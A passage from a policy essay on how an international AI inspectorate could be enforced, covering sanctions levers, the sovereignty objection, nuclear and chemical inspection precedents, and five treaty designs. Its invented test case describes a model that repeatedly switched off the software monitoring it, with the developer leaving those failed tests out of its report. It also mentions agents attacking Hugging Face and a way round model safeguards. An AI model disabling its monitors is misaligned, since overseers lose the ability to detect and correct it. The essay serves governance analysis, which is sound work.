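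WADA then changed its rules. Since April 2018, if WADA finds that an organisation has broken the anti-doping code, it can propose penalties that every federation and event organiser must apply. The organisation has 21 days to object. If it objects, the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne decides.

The first big test came soon after. WADA had demanded the Moscow laboratory's database and copied it in January 2019. Its analysts compared the data with an earlier copy from a whistle-blower and found that someone had deleted or altered records of suspicious tests. On 9 December 2019 WADA proposed a four-year ban on Russia's flag and anthem at major championships, and on Russia hosting them. Russia's anti-doping agency objected.

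A year later, the court's three arbitrators agreed that the Russian authorities had manipulated the data but cut the ban to two years. They also dropped WADA's proposed condition that Russian athletes could compete only if they showed that they had no part in the scheme. At the Tokyo Games in 2021, Russians competed under the initials of their Olympic committee and won 71 medals.

An AI inspectorate would be better off with a smaller penalty that a court confirms than with a larger one that half its members refuse to apply. In Russia's doping case, a court separate from the accuser heard Russia's arguments, shortened the penalty and left the finding of violation unchanged. Many athletes from other countries thought the penalty far too light, but it applied at two Olympic Games and a football World Cup, and no government friendly to Russia could veto it.

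### When the pressure works, and whom it spares

Thailand and Pakistan gave way because they needed something that others could withhold and knew exactly how to get it back. Banks, airports and federations applied the pressure without waiting for the Security Council. Countries that depend less on others can hold out for longer. North Korea, which trades little with the West, has refused special inspections since 1993.

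Large and well-connected countries can also avoid being listed. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but turned down Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it, because a listing needs consensus and some members objected. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating on disclosure of who really owns companies, but it never went on the grey list. This was not necessarily favouritism, since a few bad ratings don't lead to a listing under FATF's rules. Still, it is hard to imagine banks in London or Singapore treating New York as a risky place to send money. Similarly, no one blacklisted American airlines over the FAA's failures with the 737 MAX.

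The pressure works best on middle-sized countries, but the most capable AI systems are in the United States and China.

### Chips, cloud services, markets and certificates

Four things that a frontier developer needs could serve as levers.

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to take effect | Reach in the United States | Reach in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Months to years | Only if American allies act against it | Partial, because China makes chips and smugglers bring in others |
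| Cloud services | Mostly American companies | Minutes to days | Through the American government or the companies themselves | Small, except for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Access to markets | The EU and other importing countries | Weeks to years | Costs sales, but not internal use | Weak for models that anyone can download |
| Certification | The inspectorate | Days | Depends on customers, insurers and foreign regulators | Depends on the same groups |

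Chips look like the strongest lever because so few companies can make the best ones. American companies design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States has used its position against China since 2022. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory use theirs against the United States, but ASML depends on American parts and Taiwan depends on American weapons.

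An embargo also leaves existing chips running, so it can slow a developer's next generation of models but cannot stop the present one. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and 9% fail each year. A year after deliveries stop, it still has 91,000 working chips, enough to carry out three training runs in parallel, each like the 116-day run described earlier.

China can also put economic pressure on the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad licensing rules for exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of chips and motors need. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year. Each can hurt the other, but would also hurt itself. If one broke an AI agreement, the most likely penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. The inspectorate's role would be to supply facts that both governments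 had to take seriously.

Cloud companies can act much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of new EU sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A cloud company could stop a dangerous model as quickly if the developer rented chips from it. But the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so they would be enforcing the rules against themselves or their partners. No foreign government could make them shut down a model in an American data centre if the American government objected.

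Market access is the only leverage over American developers that other countries fully control. The European Commission's power of recall is the most developed form of it, but does not cover internal use. A threat to delay the next product may be more believable than a threat to withdraw one that hospitals and banks already use. Importing countries have less leverage over Chinese developers who publish their weights, because they could forbid companies to use a model but could not remove it from computers that already have it.

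The only penalty the inspectorate would control directly is withdrawing a certificate, which takes almost no resources and needs no help from a member's police. As with the grey list, the effect would come from others: insurers could refuse to cover an uncertified model, governments could refuse to buy it, and investors could ask why the company had lost its certificate. This pressure can reach a developer whose own government protects it, provided the company sells abroad, but not a secret military project, because it has no customers.

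### Automatic triggers and votes

Diplomats can delay a vote or trade it for something else, so negotiators have tried to make consequences automatic. Snapback is one example, and FATF uses a milder one. Under the rules for its last completed round of evaluations, a country automatically entered a review that could lead to listing if it scored low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two low scores. Members still had to agree on the listing itself.

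From 1995, members of the World Trade Organization had to accept a dispute panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. This worked for more than 20 years. But appeals went to a standing body of seven judges, and the United States began to block new appointments in 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, so a losing country could escape a ruling by appealing it. Russia used a similar weakness in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and Russia and China used one against the Iran panel in 2026. If penalties are to be automatic, the mandates of monitors, judges and inspectors should therefore continue until a majority votes to end them.

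Automatic rules also depend on how reliably the facts that trigger them can be established. A machine can detect that a log's fingerprint has changed, and a guard can confirm that a company kept inspectors outside for three hours, so events like these can reasonably trigger a penalty without a vote. Whether a model gives "meaningful help" to a terrorist is a matter of judgement. That question should go to the board, with the evidence and the inspectors' level of confidence, because governments will not give up control over a decision that depends on someone's opinion.

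### Incidents that unfold in days

The first sanctions on Iran took 37 months, and even the snapback of sanctions takes 30 days. METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face covered only 18 days, and most of the damage an agent does may happen within hours. Stolen weights could be copied to several continents before a board starts deliberating.

Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash, each under its own law and before anyone had established the cause. They stopped the flights because waiting was more dangerous, and left the question of blame for later. An AI treaty could also separate suspension from blame, with a short, automatic suspension of one named model and a slower procedure for deciding whether anyone had broken the rules.

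An emergency suspension would sometimes turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose, for illustration, that it lasts three days, costs the developer $30 million, and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the alarm were real. It is then worth imposing whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 3%. With stakes this unequal, the rule would be worthwhile even if most alarms were false. Developers would have good reason to resist the rule unless each suspension covered only the model concerned, lapsed automatically when inspectors could not confirm the facts, and came with compensation for obvious errors.

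The developer's own government would have to enforce the suspension, since the computers are on its territory. If the American or Chinese government refused, the inspectorate could not switch anything off. It could publish the refusal within hours, and while the incident was still going on, other governments could take the modest steps of blocking the model's traffic or warning the likely targets.

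## The sovereignty objection

A government that refuses to suspend a dangerous model may only be shielding a company, but it can also defend the refusal on principle. The argument from sovereignty runs roughly as follows:

1. International rules bind a state only if it accepts them.
2. Frontier AI is central to national security.
3. Foreign inspection would give rivals secrets or a veto.
4. Therefore no state with leading developers should accept an inspectorate, and none will.

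The conclusion combines a judgement about what is good for a country with a prediction about what its government will do, but a government may turn down inspections that would make its people safer. The American government's present opposition to new AI bodies is not evidence that such a body would harm Americans.

The judgement also depends on a comparison that the argument leaves out. Suppose two rivals have agreed on a limit. Let *q* be the chance that the other side secretly breaks it if nobody inspects, *r* the chance if inspectors visit both, and *D* the damage a violation would do. Let ℓ be the chance that inspectors leak a major secret, and *S* the damage from the leak. Inspection is in a state's interest if

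$$(q - r)D > \ell S.$$

With invented values of 50% for *q*, 20% for *r* and 10% for ℓ, inspection is worthwhile whenever a violation would do more than a third as much damage as a leak. If the chance of a leak is 60%, the violation has to be more than twice as damaging as the leak. A country that is well ahead has the most to lose from a leak and may worry less about what its rival can do, so it is the hardest to persuade. The formula also leaves out damage to other countries, which a runaway agent or an engineered virus would cause.

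### Consent to rules that change

The premise about consent is legally sound, but it isn't an argument against treaties. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal. It argued that the Treaty of Versailles could not take away its right to act as a neutral country. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that the right to enter into international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty.

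Germans could reply that they had signed the treaty only because they had lost a war. Nobody could force the United States or China to sign an AI treaty in that way, but they could still be bound by rules that did not exist when they consented, because the technical committee proposed earlier could change tests and thresholds within weeks. The governing board could overrule the committee, but a state outvoted on the board could protect itself only by leaving the treaty.

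### Security, and who is ahead

Frontier AI's importance to national security, which few officials would dispute, does not by itself rule out international inspections. Nuclear missiles and nerve agents also mattered to national security, and great powers accepted inspections of both because they feared each other's weapons.

The objector could better reply that a missile count reveals little about how to build a missile, while an AI inspector might see a training method that a rival could use the next day. A common limit also affects a leader and a follower differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert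 system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the Chinese government objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A limit above both countries' current level would let China catch up, and the United States would lose its lead if the limit were set below the American level.

Nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty in 1946. The American delegate to the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect for violations. No country would be able to veto punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime, and the talks failed.

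### Secrets and vetoes

The fear of espionage is well founded, since American intelligence used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Secure rooms and blinded instruments reduce the risk, but the methods that would protect secrets best are still at the pilot stage. Even governments that demand access tend to become reluctant to grant it. During the INF talks of 1987, American negotiators proposed inspections almost anywhere in both countries. They retreated that summer as Soviet agreement began to look likely, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter American weapons plants and intelligence sites.

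For most of the forty years before 1986, Soviet governments dismissed on-site inspection as espionage. In September of that year, in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on its soil, with no right of refusal. So a confident forecast that a great power will never open its sites has been wrong before. But the change took four decades and a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so it offers little reassurance given how fast AI is developing.

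Whether an inspectorate gives foreign governments a veto depends on its design. One that can only report does not. OPCW inspectors, for example, can embarrass the American government but can't close an American plant. At the Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing gives foreign governments no veto if national regulators issue the licences, but if an international board issues them, its members could hold up a competitor's model.

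The power to trigger even a three-day emergency suspension is a small veto. A rival that could trigger ten suspensions a year with false alarms would keep a model offline for a month in total. The treaty could prevent this by letting only the secretariat start a suspension, on evidence it has independently verified.

### Chemical inspections under American law

The United States has accepted foreign inspectors at some of its most sensitive military sites. OPCW inspectors monitored the plants that destroyed its chemical weapons until the last munition was gone in July 2023. But it set terms of its own. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, and Congress passed an implementing law the following year. Three of the limits matter for AI:

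- The president may refuse an inspection that may threaten American national security interests.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- If a site's owner does not consent to a visit, officials need a warrant. For a challenge inspection, a judge must find probable cause.

The American law that lets the president refuse an inspection contradicts the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets only the OPCW's council stop a challenge inspection. Critics warned that other countries would copy the law. No president has publicly used this power, and nobody knows whether one would, since no state has requested a challenge inspection. The law has still weakened the convention's credibility somewhat, because any government that wants to refuse inspectors can cite it.

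The rule against taking samples out of the country would do less harm in an AI treaty than it does in chemical inspections. To analyse a sample, chemists need a laboratory that other countries trust, and it may be abroad. Inspectors can test an AI model on the developer's premises, so keeping the weights and logs in the country would not hinder them much if they can bring computers they trust.

Warrants are harder to avoid, because the American constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches. The government could make access a condition of operating a large data centre, which would reduce disputes over consent. Otherwise an AI inspectorate would have to secure the logs before anyone went to court.

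### Inspections in nuclear-armed countries

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires no inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Agreements based on such voluntary offers took effect in Britain in 1978, the United States in 1980, France in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989.

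Each state lists the plants that the IAEA may inspect and can remove them from the list. The agency selects only a few because it prefers to spend its money where diverted material could create a new nuclear-armed state. Its annual conclusion covers only the material at those few plants.

All five nuclear-weapon states later accepted versions of the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access. The Chinese and Russian versions mainly concern nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The American version, in force since January 2009, includes every provision of the standard text but bars inspectors from "activities with direct national security significance" and from related places and information. The American government decides what this exclusion covers.

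These gaps did little damage to the treaty's main purpose of stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons, because everyone already knew that the five had them. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would most need to check developers in the United States and China. If those governments could choose which data centres to list, a clean report would be almost no evidence that they were keeping to a limit.

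A voluntary offer could still be a useful start. In 1964 the United States opened a power reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, to the IAEA, which gave the young agency practice at a large plant. AI inspectors similarly need practice at a frontier developer, and a trial visit would teach them more than a rehearsal at a university.

### Countries without leading developers

Countries without leading developers have the opposite complaint. They expect to live under rules that the powerful write and then escape. They have grounds for this in the nuclear treaty, which reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a device before 1967 and requires all other members to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, after India had tested bombs outside the treaty. By staying out, India eventually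 got better terms than many members had. In 2008 the United States led other suppliers in opening nuclear trade to India, which put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept the rest for its own purposes.

Brazil joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has refused the Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. In 2004 it insisted on hiding parts of its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors to protect the design. The agency settled for checking what went into and came out of them. Smaller countries also have secrets to protect, and their resentment of the nuclear powers can reduce inspectors' access even where nobody suspects a weapons programme.

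An AI inspectorate would seem to reverse the nuclear bargain. Its inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China, while countries with no large data centres would have little to inspect. That would make it fairer than the nuclear system, provided the US and Chinese governments did not exempt themselves.

As training gets cheaper, however, a fixed capability limit would affect developers in more countries, perhaps just as they become competitive. Chip tracking would cover every buyer from the start. Pressure from markets and certification, like that from FATF's grey list, would most affect countries that need foreign chips and models. A country could therefore lose access to chips for breaking a rule that an American military project is free to break.

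Three treaty terms would answer much of the sovereignty objection. The limits should depend on what a model can do, not on which countries had such models when the treaty was signed. Countries without developers need enough seats to block rule changes that would exempt the leaders. In return for their consent, they should also get benefits such as prompt warnings about incidents and help with testing the models their hospitals and banks use. The leaders' privileges could go as far as they do at the IAEA, where the outgoing board designates 13 of the 35 board members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. The American and Chinese governments would surely expect permanent seats on an AI board, but those seats need not carry a veto.

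### The American order of June 2026

Foreign users of American models are already subject to another country's veto. On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order under which developers may give the US government an early look at their most capable models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the preview is voluntary but that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. By contrast, a published law sets out the powers of the EU's AI Office.

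On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

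Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. It also supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but one exercised through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious commercial interest in this account, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

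Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British officials had no say in the order. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian soon afterwards. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive.

In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access by the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

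The episode supports the claim that governments see frontier AI as a matter of national security, but it weakens the rest of the objection. A government that can switch off a model used around the world, on evidence it does not disclose, already exercises the kind of veto it would refuse to accept from others. The order also weakens the case for leaving safety entirely to national authorities. RUSI expects it to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on published Chinese ones, and an American regulator could not switch off either.

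An inspectorate would not have prevented the order, but it could have examined the evidence under seal and told other governments whether the danger was real. A treaty could also require emergency suspensions to apply equally to foreign and domestic users unless the evidence justified a difference.

### What governments wanted in late 2026

Before a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers agreed on principles for emerging technology intended to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

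G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reports that a Russian ambassador said on 4 December that members still disagreed about parts of the draft declaration. The G20 cannot create a binding inspectorate, but a sentence in the declaration opposing new institutions would give reluctant governments something to cite.

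At the Security Council on 23 September, the heads of AI companies were more open to international checks than the American government was. France had called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face OpenAI's agents had targeted in July, warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and the rest.

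Their support weakens the argument that developers cannot tolerate inspection, though none of them offered inspectors a right of entry. Amodei supported verification but still cared who was ahead, having written that month that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger".

The Chinese government prefers institutions in which it would have an equal voice. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asserted that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and supported UN talks on an international institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. These proposals deal mostly with cooperation, standards and help for poorer countries, and contain no plan for foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he said AI must remain "always under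 human control". Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

The two governments did agree at that summit to hold a regular dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. They did not say which incidents would count or what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent had argued for "moving from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). In November he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and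 Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Neither the channel nor the military pledge involves any verification. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require strategic trust, only a recognition of shared vulnerabilities. That explains why both governments could accept it, but it does little to reassure a doubter because each side decides what to report. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

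For now, the evidence supports the prediction that neither government will accept an inspectorate. The claim that neither should accept one is much weaker. It is persuasive against a body whose foreign staff could copy weights or whose board could stop a training run, but not against one that runs agreed tests on the developer's own machines and reports the results.

### What each concession costs

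Negotiators can address parts of the sovereignty objection with terms that great powers have accepted before, but each of these terms makes a report that finds no violations somewhat less convincing.

| Term | Worry it answers | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A rival learns secrets and gives none away | Inspections end when either side stops, and other countries depend on the two |
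| National-security exemption | Foreigners see military work | Forbidden work can move to exempt sites |
| Right to refuse a visit | Inspectors reach a vital secret | A state can refuse the one visit that matters |
| Records stay in the country | Inspectors take secrets home | Small, if inspectors trust the computers they use |
| Mixed teams | Inspectors spy or favour their own side | Small, but a rival may distrust a team without its own nationals |
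| Right to leave | The rules change after ratification | A state can comply until it is ready to break the limit |

Reciprocal inspections work best when both sides are at a similar technical level. If American developers are ahead, a Chinese inspector in San Francisco may learn more than an American inspector in Hangzhou. Mixed teams can reduce that problem. American and Chinese experts could design the tests and check the equipment together, and inspectors from third countries could then run the tests at the developer. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar compromise. A state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, but the host may refuse to admit the observer.

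Exemptions weaken the treaty more than any other concession unless it limits their size. Suppose a country has a million chips and exempts 5% of them for its armed forces. Those 50,000 chips could complete the hypothetical 116-day training run in about 70 days. With a cap of 5,000 exempt chips, the same run would take almost two years. Inspectors could enforce the cap by counting chips at the gate, without learning what the chips compute. However, armed forces will probably want many more than 5,000. An exemption for running models but not for training them would suit the armed forces better, but inspectors would need reliable monitoring devices to tell the two uses apart.

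A right to leave is unavoidable, and almost every arms control treaty has one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. When North Korea left in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. An AI treaty should therefore require the full notice period each time a state announces its withdrawal, and keep inspectors in place until that period ends.

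The length of the notice period also matters. If a state gives 90 days' notice of withdrawal and then starts the 116-day run on 30,000 chips, other governments have 206 days to respond. With 300,000 chips, the run takes about 12 days, which cuts the warning to about 102 days. Requiring a year's notice would make up for the lost time, but the longer the period, the harder it will be to persuade a government that it can leave if the rules come to work against its interests.

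## Complete designs for an AI inspectorate, tested on one case

An inspectorate's mandate, access, money and penalties have to work together, since a right of entry achieves little if nobody can act on what the inspectors find. Researchers have published many plans for complete agreements since 2023, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares them. Five designs cover much of the range: a new treaty organisation, an agency built up in phases, a training cap led by the United States and China, inspections between those two countries only, and no new body.

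An invented case helps to compare the designs. A developer in the United States or China trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't sell the model but lets its own staff use it for research. The company ran 43 safety tests. The model passed 40, and in the other three it repeatedly switched off the software monitoring it. The company's declaration lists the model and only the 40 tests it passed. On a Monday morning, an engineer who has seen the other three results decides to report them. The government wants to avoid a scandal at its leading AI company.

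### A treaty organisation with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation that deals with states and industry as the OPCW does but relies mainly on continuous monitoring, like the test-ban organisation. Its monitoring network would collect power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and equipment readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

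In the invented case, the network would detect nothing, because the chips are where the company declared them and leaving three results out of a report doesn't change how much electricity it uses. An automatic trigger spares states from accusing a great power, but only when the violation affects computing. The engineer's report is not among the proposed grounds for a visit, so a member state would have to take it up and make the accusation. Otherwise the results would stay hidden at least until a routine visit, and even then inspectors would have to think to ask for them.

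Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that staffing, the sensitivity of the triggers and the terms of access still have to be worked out. They set aside the question of whether the United States and China would sign, and propose no budget or penalties. The missing terms of access matter most in this case. If the organisation copied the OPCW's time limits for declared plants, inspectors could reach the developer's offices within about 39 hours of the host being notified, but they might have no right to see the developer's test results.

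### An agency built up in phases

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of existing institutions. National AI institutes would start by testing frontier models, then share data and methods. Governments would turn the best methods into common standards at their regular AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their published promises, and try out remote monitoring. It would try inspecting data centres only in the last phase, for example by checking randomly chosen chips for tampering with their monitoring features. Like the IAEA, it would also help its members benefit from the technology.

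A separate Secure Chips Agreement would provide the penalty. Its members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's standards. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

In the early phases, the engineer could at best report to a national institute. Later, the agency could compare the company's declaration with national testers' findings, but this would help only if the testers had examined a model that was not on sale. In the last phase, inspectors who looked at random chips would find nothing wrong with them, so they would need to test the model themselves or read the company's records. Belfield says states could eventually let the agency run tests in data centres, but sets no timetable for this and no budget for the agency.

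The chip penalty would also have little effect on China or the United States. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, partly because of existing American export controls and fears of espionage. The United States would be a member, but the penalty would work only if its government helped punish its own developers.

### A cap on training, run by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations until researchers had solved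 the main safety problems, which could take decades.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because such improvements have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year.

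The United States and China would form an executive council in which each had a veto. Together they would set and pay the budget, approve challenge inspections and decide whether a country had broken the treaty. Penalties would range from extra monitoring to sanctions and the loss of chips. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb another country's data centres.

The developer in the invented case would already be in violation, because its training run was 120 times the cap. But it could have caused similar trouble with a model like the small distilled one described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10²³ operations to train. The draft defines training as computing that adjusts a model's weights, so using a larger model to write the training text would not count as training. Inspectors could still have refused permission if distillation was not on the treaty's list of approved techniques.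 Suppose they approved the run, and the three missing results concern this smaller model.

The engineer would have unusually strong protection on paper, with a confidential reporting channel, a ban on retaliation, and asylum for the family. However, the draft requires the treaty's technical staff to give the American and Chinese governments all the information they receive, without filtering it. Another clause requires the staff to protect informants' names, and the draft doesn't specify which requirement takes priority. An engineer whose own government is one of the recipients would have good reason to hesitate before reporting anything.

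The technical staff could test the model, but they would need a challenge inspection to search the developer's offices. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Foreign officials could meanwhile search people leaving the site, a power the Chemical Weapons Convention does not give inspectors. But the 24 hours would start only after both governments, including the accused one, had agreed to the inspection. The accused government could also veto a finding of violation.

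This veto does not apply to an attack. A government with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project could attack on its own, and the council would review the attack afterwards. That government could try sanctions first, but would have no agreed finding to justify them. This is dangerous because the accused government can block the peaceful steps that might show an attack to be unnecessary.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than what an existing one is doing. In the invented case, the danger comes from a model that the company has finished training and its staff already use.

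### Inspections between the United States and China only

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and question staff, but could not change anything. Most companies already record much of this, so the inspectors would need no new technology. They could check whether companies follow detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

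*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest arrangement. The two governments would declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations with records of chip use and request managed access if the two didn't match. Each side would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of market access.

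Inspectors already working inside the company could find the three missing results on Monday afternoon if they knew where to look. The engineer could not safely tell them, because doing so would risk an espionage charge. The company would not have broken any rule under the arrangement Daley examines, since it had declared the training run and the agreement doesn't cover test results.

AI Frontiers doesn't name a judge to settle disputes. If a Chinese inspector reported that an American model had switched off its monitoring, the American government could reply that the inspector had misread the logs. AI Frontiers suggests that a country denied access could fall back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs, but none of these would establish who was right about the logs. Each government would presumably pay its own inspectors, though AI Frontiers doesn't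 discuss the cost.

The two proposals also differ on how much inspections would expose secrets. AI Frontiers argues that they would reveal little more than a determined state can already steal. This underestimates how much more an inspector could learn by reading everything legally than a spy who gets fragments and risks arrest. Daley argues more convincingly that better analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also lets them infer more secrets from the same data. The host then shares less, so the other side becomes less sure that the host is complying and asks for more access.

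### National testing and an incident channel

Instead of creating a new body, governments could also rely on their own regulators and on the channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 for reporting incidents to each other. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests using the two countries' dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

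Other proposals would give national governments more information about their own developers. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), American developers would report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and within four business days of any important change. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, recommends protecting employees who report dangers to the government and setting up secure ways for governments to share what they learn.

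The engineer would probably be safest reporting to their own government, if the law protects such reports. A national government can also act quickly. War on the Rocks describes the 24 hours before the American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. But in the invented case the government wants to avoid a scandal, and other countries would have little reason to believe it if it said nothing was wrong.

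It may also be unclear who would investigate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, decisions about releases or talks with China about reducing risks. It describes a similar problem in China. A Chinese official who received a reassuring message through the incident channel might not know which American agency had tested the model, or whether any had.

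The table compares the five designs in the invented case. It assumes the smaller model for the cap on training and uses AI Frontiers' version of inspections between the two countries.

| Design | Who may enter | How soon | What they may see | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Its inspectors, if a state asks or a routine visit is due | Not set; about 39 hours under OPCW limits | Not set | Not set; a board of member states if it follows the OPCW | Not set |
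| Agency built up in phases | National regulators; agency inspectors in the last phase | Not set | Published documents, later sampled chips and perhaps the model | The agency | Members stop selling chips to the country |
| Cap on training | Inspectors accepted by both the host and the accuser | 24 hours after the United States and China agree | Training code and data, chip use, the model, and the suspected site | The United States and China, each with a veto | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, attack |
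| US–China inspections | The rival's inspectors, who are already there | The same day | Logs, messages, code and staff | Each government for itself | Export controls, sabotage or the end of the agreement |
| National testing | The home government's officials | About a day, if the government wants to act | Whatever national law allows | The home government | A suspension, a fine or nothing |

### Chips, documents and who hears the result

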